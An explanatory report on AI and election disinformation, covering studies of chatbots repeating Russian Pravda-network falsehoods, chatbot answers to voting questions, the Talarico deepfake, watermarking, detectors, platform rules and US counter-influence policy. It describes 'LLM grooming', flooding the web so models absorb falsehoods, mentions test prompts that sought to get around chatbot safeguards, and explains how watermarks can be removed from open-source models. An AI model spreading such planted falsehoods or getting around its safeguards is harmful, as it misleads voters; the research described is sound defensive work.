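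One episode doesn't show how often chatbots make this mistake. They also make the opposite mistake of taking AI-made videos for real ones. NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, gave three leading chatbots videos made with Sora, OpenAI's video generator. The chatbots failed to recognise the videos as AI-made in 78 to 95 per cent of prompts, depending on the chatbot.

Researchers have studied Russian propaganda in chatbots more closely, and two tests a few weeks apart produced very different results. In March 2025, NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated false Russian claims from the Pravda network 33 per cent of the time. The network consists of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. It published an estimated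 3.6 million articles in 2024, but one of its English sites had only 955 visitors a month. NewsGuard concluded that the network was writing for machines, a tactic known as "LLM grooming", which means filling the web with falsehoods so that language models learn them in training or find them in searches.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, put 13 questions about Russian falsehoods to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok on 22 April 2025. They asked from Manchester and Bern, repeating each question four times in each city to allow for randomness. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 per cent) supported the false claim.

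Much of the gap probably comes from the wording of the questions. NewsGuard tested 15 claims with three kinds of prompt. "Innocent" prompts were neutral questions about the claim, "leading" prompts assumed it was true, and "malign" prompts were designed to get the chatbot to write misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting round its safeguards. Alyukov and colleagues asked only neutral questions and requested a yes or no. Both studies tested the false claim that Ukraine's president had banned Donald Trump's social network. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it, while NewsGuard asked, "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim.

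NewsGuard's report gives a single rate for all three kinds of prompt. If its neutral questions had failed only 5 per cent of the time, the other two kinds would have had to fail about 48 per cent of the time to produce the overall figure. That is possible, but wording can't be the whole explanation, because four of ten chatbots said yes when NewsGuard asked neutrally whether fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump. NewsGuard also tested more chatbots than Alyukov and colleagues did, and it counted answers that repeated a claim with only a warning to be careful as misinformation. By the time Alyukov and colleagues asked about five of the same claims, NewsGuard's debunking had been online for weeks and may have helped the chatbots answer correctly.

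Both tests asked only about known falsehoods, so neither figure is the error rate an ordinary user would encounter. The 5 per cent figure is closer to what a neutral questioner would get, while the 33 per cent figure includes people who already believe the claim or want to spread it. A later NewsGuard test supports the view that results depend on who is asking. In 2026, its staff asked Anthropic's Claude about pro-Kremlin falsehoods as typical users would, and NewsGuard found that the chatbot repeated them 15 per cent of the time.

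The two teams also disagree about the cause. Alyukov and colleagues think data voids are a better explanation than grooming. Pravda sites appeared among the sources of 34 answers, all to questions about obscure details, such as whether the Pentagon supervised 13 biological laboratories in Armenia. None were answers to questions about widely debunked stories, such as whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine. If Pravda had corrupted the models generally, its sites should have appeared for those stories too.

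This is good evidence about which questions lead chatbots to Pravda, but it doesn't explain most of the false answers. Only four of the 21 used a Pravda link as support, and Gemini, which gave 14 of the 21, never cited Pravda. Alyukov and colleagues accept that they can't rule out other causes, including models making things up. NewsGuard's data have a similar gap. About 151 of its 450 answers repeated a falsehood, but only 56 of the 450 linked to a false Pravda story.

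Grooming and data voids are compatible explanations. A network that publishes millions of articles will fill many voids, whether or not it targets them, as Chinese outlets did in news searches. In 2026 NewsGuard found that leading chatbots spread false pro-China claims 33 per cent of the time in Mandarin and 24 per cent in English. NewsGuard links the difference to the dominance of state-sponsored content in Mandarin, which would fit an explanation based on which sources are available.

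### Questions about voting

An answer to an ordinary question about registration or polling places can be true and still leave out what the voter needs. States United, an American organisation that works on elections, measured both factual errors and omissions in *AI and Elections* (2026). It put common voter questions to ChatGPT and to Google's search engine, which provides AI answers. In September and October 2025, it collected 497 responses about six states, and found factual errors in 6.9 per cent of Google's and 8.2 per cent of ChatGPT's. In January and February 2026, it collected 402 responses, almost all about Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania, and found no factual errors.

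The results improved partly because, from about 2 February, Google often replaced its written answers to election questions with a list of links, which contained no statements for researchers to mark as wrong. At least 79 of the 402 responses were such lists. ChatGPT continued to write full answers, so its improvement is stronger evidence, although the second round covered fewer states.

The answers were incomplete far more often than they were inaccurate. When asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9 per cent of its answers, and Google left them out in 44.4 per cent of its written answers. Arizona was the hardest case, with at least nine candidates and more still able to file. A voter who relied on such a list might not learn that a candidate was running, even if every name on it was correct.

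States United also checked whether the answers mentioned the state's official election website, where a voter could confirm them. ChatGPT's answers did so 39.4 per cent of the time and Google's written answers 55.6 per cent. But when asked about the nearest polling place, ChatGPT mentioned the official site in 88.2 per cent of its answers, probably because it cannot answer without the voter's address. These tests ended in February, so they don't cover the final months of the campaign, when deadlines were close and new claims about candidates were appearing.

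### The Talarico video

One such claim appeared on 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas. A video, probably AI-generated, falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, of sexual misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it in a day, before X suspended the account that posted it. Researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russian group that makes videos of fake whistleblowers and in 2024 spread a similar accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice-president.

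Brandt analysed the case for the Council on Foreign Relations on 2 November, the day before the election. She reported NewsGuard's finding that, almost 24 hours after the video appeared, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the accusation when asked whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, also repeated it and cited pages that didn't mention it.

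Brandt attributed the result to a data void, because the accusation was so new that journalists had not yet published a rebuttal that the chatbots could find. She argued that a chatbot gives propaganda "the authority of an answer rather than a post". She doubted that Storm-1516 had deliberately targeted chatbots and thought it might have benefited by accident, but she saw the result as a continuation of Russia's long practice of placing its material with sources that people trust. In 2024, for example, Russia had secretly paid American influencers.

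Brandt also argued that chatbots helped the falsehood reach a much broader audience than a social media post could. The evidence for this is thin, because nobody has published how many people asked a chatbot about Talarico, though the number who saw the video is known. Someone who asks about a particular accusation against a candidate has probably already heard it. The greater danger in this case was that a doubtful voter would try to check the story and a chatbot would falsely confirm it, when Texans were already voting.

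## What the authors advise democracies to do

Wirtschafter gives the fullest advice in her January 2024 Brookings report. She recommends measures for the software that makes a fake, the platforms that spread it and the people who have to recognise it, stages she calls development, distribution and detection. She admits that all these measures together are unlikely to solve the problem.

### Marking AI content at the source

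Wirtschafter wants AI companies to quickly apply watermarks and provenance records as "a first line of defense" against fake election content. *Detecting AI fingerprints* (Srinivasan, 2024), a Brookings guide from the same month, explains how both methods work and how people can defeat them.

A language model writes one word at a time, choosing partly at random among plausible next words. To watermark the text, the developer uses a secret key to make the model favour some of those words over others, depending on what came before. Readers notice nothing, but software with the key can count the favoured words. Suppose chance alone would make half the words in a text favoured ones. If a 200-word letter contains 140 of them, the odds of that without a watermark are about one in a hundred million. In a 20-word post, 14 favoured words is the same proportion, but chance produces at least that many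 about 6 per cent of the time. Watermarks therefore work better for the long letters and articles that Brandt worried about than for short posts.

Hiding a pattern in text also requires some freedom in how the text is written. There are many ways to tell a children's story, fewer ways to write correct computer code, and only one way to reproduce the Declaration of Independence. Pictures leave more room for a hidden pattern. One method puts the pattern into the random static an image generator starts from, and a detector runs the process backwards to find it.

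Srinivasan warned that developers might refuse to use watermarks that made their products worse. Google has since tested watermarking on 20 million live exchanges with its chatbot Gemini and found that it made no significant difference to users' ratings. Google now watermarks all its AI-generated content, according to Science News Explores' *Google now adds watermarks to all its AI-generated content*.

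Evasion is a harder problem. Each company's detector recognises only that company's watermark, so a negative result may mean that someone used another model. Anyone who downloads an open-source model may be able to turn off its watermark by deleting a few lines of code. Srinivasan concluded that watermarks would mostly identify the output of popular commercial models and would be of little use during elections, because a determined deceiver can choose a model without one. Wirtschafter accepts this weakness but still wants companies to use watermarks. That is reasonable, since watermarks can catch careless users, who may be numerous, but they won't stop a foreign intelligence service.

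The best-known standard for provenance records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose members include Microsoft and Adobe. It protects each record with cryptography that reveals any tampering. But a screenshot or re-recording produces a new file with no record, so the method is better at showing that a cooperative source's footage is genuine than at exposing a fake. A newspaper could use it to defend a real video that a politician calls a deepfake, as long as whoever filmed the video used equipment or software that supports the standard.

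### Limits on candidate deepfakes

Wirtschafter also suggested laws against deceptive AI depictions of candidates. She cited a bipartisan Senate bill, the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, which would ban such depictions of federal candidates in political advertisements. She thought the bill was narrow, because advertising is a small part of campaigning and officials who never run for office can also be targets. Heavy spending on AI-made advertisements in the 2026 midterms showed that advertising mattered more than she expected. Any such law also depends on telling real from fake, and a court or regulator might mistake a real but damaging recording for an AI-made one, or accept a fake as real.

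Her other idea was for AI companies to require extra information from anyone who wants to generate a candidate's likeness. Campaigns could still do so after verifying their identity. She conceded that this would not stop people who use adapted open-source models. It would also do little about the advertisements of 2026, because their sponsors were mostly known. To prevent those, companies would also have to check whether the person shown had agreed.

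Brazil adopted a much broader ban. In February 2024 its Superior Electoral Court prohibited deepfakes in campaign material, whether they help or harm a candidate, and even if the person shown consents. Campaigns must label other AI-made material. A candidate who uses a deepfake can be barred from running or, if elected, removed from office. The penalties give campaigns a strong reason to obey, but an anonymous or foreign operator has no candidacy to lose. A low number of fakes in Brazil's local elections that year wouldn't prove the ban worked, since fakes were also few in the United States, which had no national ban.

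### What platforms can do

Wirtschafter argued that the Slovak clip would barely have mattered if it had not spread online. She asked platforms to close gaps like the one for audio in Meta's policy, and to decide whether their rules also applied to partly edited material. Meta announced in April 2024 that it would label AI-made audio and images as well as video.

She also proposed a shared database of political fakes, modelled on one that technology companies use against terrorist material. When Facebook removed a fake, it would add the file's hash, a number that software calculates from the file to identify it. Other platforms could then check new uploads against the list without exchanging the file itself or any user's details. But somebody has to identify a fake before its hash can go on the list, so the database would help least in the first hours, which matter most just before a vote.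 Wirtschafter herself warned that platforms would have to pay for more moderators, and that users are now spread across many services, some decentralised, whose owners don't all care about the problem.

Since then, the largest platforms have relied less on their own staff. Wirtschafter's 2026 Brookings article on Iran describes how Meta reduced its investment in fact-checking and moved towards notes written by users on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, as X had done earlier. She sees value in this approach because it can build trust. But in a crisis, a company can't tell volunteers when to turn up or what to check, whereas it can move employees to the most urgent work. The rule for showing a note also stays the same no matter how fast a falsehood is spreading. On X, the share of notes that raters found helpful has fallen over time.

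During the Iran war, X said that users who posted AI-made videos of the conflict without disclosing it would lose their share of advertising revenue for 90 days. This penalty addresses the profit motive that Wirtschafter had described, but X finds offenders through information attached to the file, which people can remove, or through notes that raters found helpful, which are rare. Losing revenue also doesn't deter a government that posts propaganda for reasons other than money.

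### Detectors, data and voter education

Detection software that looks for traces of AI needs no help from the company that made the model. Srinivasan reported accuracies of 96 and 95 per cent for two deepfake detectors, but warned that such figures mislead when fakes are rare. Suppose that 75 of every 1,000 posts are AI-made, close to the share of notes on X that mentioned AI in early 2026. A detector catches 90 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the real posts. On average, it would produce these results:

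| | Flagged as AI | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made posts | 67.5 | 7.5 | 75 |
| Real posts | 92.5 | 832.5 | 925 |
| All posts | 160 | 840 | 1,000 |

Only about 42 per cent of the flagged posts are AI-made. The detector labels 90 per cent of all posts correctly, but a program that called every post real would label 92.5 per cent correctly. If the detector wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of real posts, 88 per cent of its flags would be correct. At that rate, a platform that screened a million posts would still mislabel about 9,250 real ones.

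Each time a detector wrongly flags real content as AI-generated, it can help someone who wants to deny the truth. During the Iran war, researchers documented investigators who used supposed AI detectors to dismiss authentic images. A flag is therefore better used as a reason for human review than as a verdict. Srinivasan also expected detectors to get worse as AI output became more realistic, and OpenAI had already withdrawn its own text detector because it was so inaccurate. Wirtschafter calls detection an arms race but wants companies and foundations to spend more on it.

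Her request for data is better supported. She wants laws that require platforms to open their data to outside researchers, as the European Union's Digital Services Act does, and she wants access to extend beyond universities to think tanks and civil society groups. In 2026 she was still relying on X's notes. Better data could correct exaggerated fears, which feed the liar's dividend.

Of the recommendations, voter education goes out of date fastest. Wirtschafter listed signs of AI-generated media, such as odd pauses in a recording or lips out of time with speech, but acknowledged in 2024 that these tips were already unreliable and would become less useful as models improved. By 2026 she was putting more emphasis on platforms, which she said should warn users during a crisis when a claim was uncertain or its source unreliable. Platforms can issue these warnings without establishing how a video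 was made.

### Exposing foreign operations

In her Senate statement, published by Brookings, Brandt also supported provenance records and better platform rules. She urged journalists and researchers to keep exposing influence operations, including those that don't use AI. She called elections "a flashpoint, but not the start or endpoint", because foreign governments exploit many divisive events and combine several kinds of interference. Protection that begins a few weeks before a vote and ends on election day would miss much of this interference.

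Brandt later did this work in government as the first director of the Foreign Malign Influence Center, from 2023 to 2025. The center was part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies. Her official biography credits the center with a process for applying the agencies' forensic skills to foreign campaigns that used AI, and with sharing information more actively than in any earlier election. In 2024 the center published regular notices on the aims and methods of China, Iran and Russia. Just Security's *What Just Happened?*, which criticizes the center's later dismantling, says the center's openness helped both parties quickly debunk a Russian video that appeared to show someone destroying mail-in ballots in Pennsylvania.

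On 20 August 2025 the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that other offices would absorb the center's work. According to ODNI's *Fact Sheet*, this was because other intelligence offices already monitored foreign influence, which made the center redundant, and because the previous administration had used it and its predecessors to justify suppressing speech. The change would save at least $7 million a year, about 1 per cent of the savings in Gabbard's whole reorganisation.

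Emerson Brooking, who studies foreign disinformation at the Atlantic Council, disputed the first reason in Gulf News' *US intelligence chief Tulsi Gabbard slashes workforce, cuts budget by $700m*. He said the center "was supposed to solve for redundancy" by combining the agencies' assessments and notifying decision-makers. He also said Gabbard was ending it "in all but name", since it legally exists until the end of 2028. The administration had already closed related units at the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and the Justice Department.

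The effects were visible before the midterms. In March 2026 the intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment left out foreign threats to US elections for the first time since Russia's 2016 operation, according to a CNN report carried by the television station KVIA. A joint task force of the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command had worked on every federal election since 2018, but the Miami Herald (2026) reported that in late April the general in charge of both agencies didn't know whether anyone had set it up for the midterms.

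The government continued some of this work. In late September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cyber and intelligence agencies to prioritise election defence (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Hegseth orders cyber, intelligence agencies to prioritize election defense*). Two days before the vote, CNN found that intelligence officials were still tracking Russian, Chinese and Iranian efforts, but that cuts had made it harder to pass the information to election officials. Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (2026) quotes CNN's finding that the channels for sharing this information were at their weakest since 2016. The cuts therefore mainly weakened the government's ability to warn people, the part of the work that Brandt had emphasised. It is unknown how much difference more warnings would have made to voters.

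### The free-speech objection

Gabbard's second reason is part of a wider argument that official warnings about disinformation amount to censorship. ODNI cites October 2020, when Twitter removed a New York Post story about a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son Hunter. Intelligence officials had been in touch with Twitter, Facebook and Google about the story in the name of countering foreign influence. This happened during Donald Trump's first term, about three years before Brandt became director, so it is weak evidence about her center. Just Security says the center never recommended censoring any source. Still, the laptop was genuine, and the episode shows that concern about foreign operations can lead a platform to suppress a true story just before an election.

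Norman Eisen, a former US ambassador who had written about AI and democracy for Brookings, testified before a House subcommittee in a personal capacity. In *Testimony of Ambassador Norman L. Eisen (Ret.)*, Eisen (2024) argued that officials don't violate the First Amendment when they tell social media companies about posts that endanger the public or democracy, such as false claims that election workers had destroyed Trump ballots. He said officials may also tell AI companies their views on safety. He thought a federal judge in Louisiana had been wrong to restrict the Biden administration's contacts with platforms.

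A request from an official who can regulate or investigate a company may sound like a threat. Eisen's argument works for information that a platform is free to ignore, but not for pressure, and outsiders can't always tell the two apart. The Supreme Court did not settle where the boundary lay in that case, because it ruled in June 2024 that the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue. Publishing warnings, as Brandt's center did, avoids some of the problem because the public can see what the government said.

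Laws against deepfakes restrict speakers directly, so the free-speech objection to them is stronger. California passed a law in 2024 against deceptive AI-made election content, and the maker of a parody video of Kamala Harris sued. A federal judge blocked most of the law that October, finding that it restricted far more speech than necessary. A rule broad enough to cover every harmful fake will probably also cover some satire, which often puts invented words in a politician's mouth.

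Wirtschafter argues that rules "should focus on the harms of these outputs", whatever tool someone used. Such rules would cover an old video with a false caption as well as a deepfake, and would leave campaigns free to use AI for translation or to reach more voters. The Federal Election Commission took a similar approach in September 2024. It decided that the existing ban on fraudulently speaking for another candidate applies whatever technology a person uses, and did not write a new rule for AI.

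Focusing on harm does not remove the free-speech problem, because somebody must decide which content is false and harmful, and critics of the center don't trust officials to make that decision. Labeling AI content requires only the narrower judgment of how it was made, though detectors often can't determine this. Several of Wirtschafter's proposals, including watermarks and checks on users who generate depictions of candidates, also depend on which tool was used to make the content, so they would not have affected the story about immigrants eating cats and dogs.
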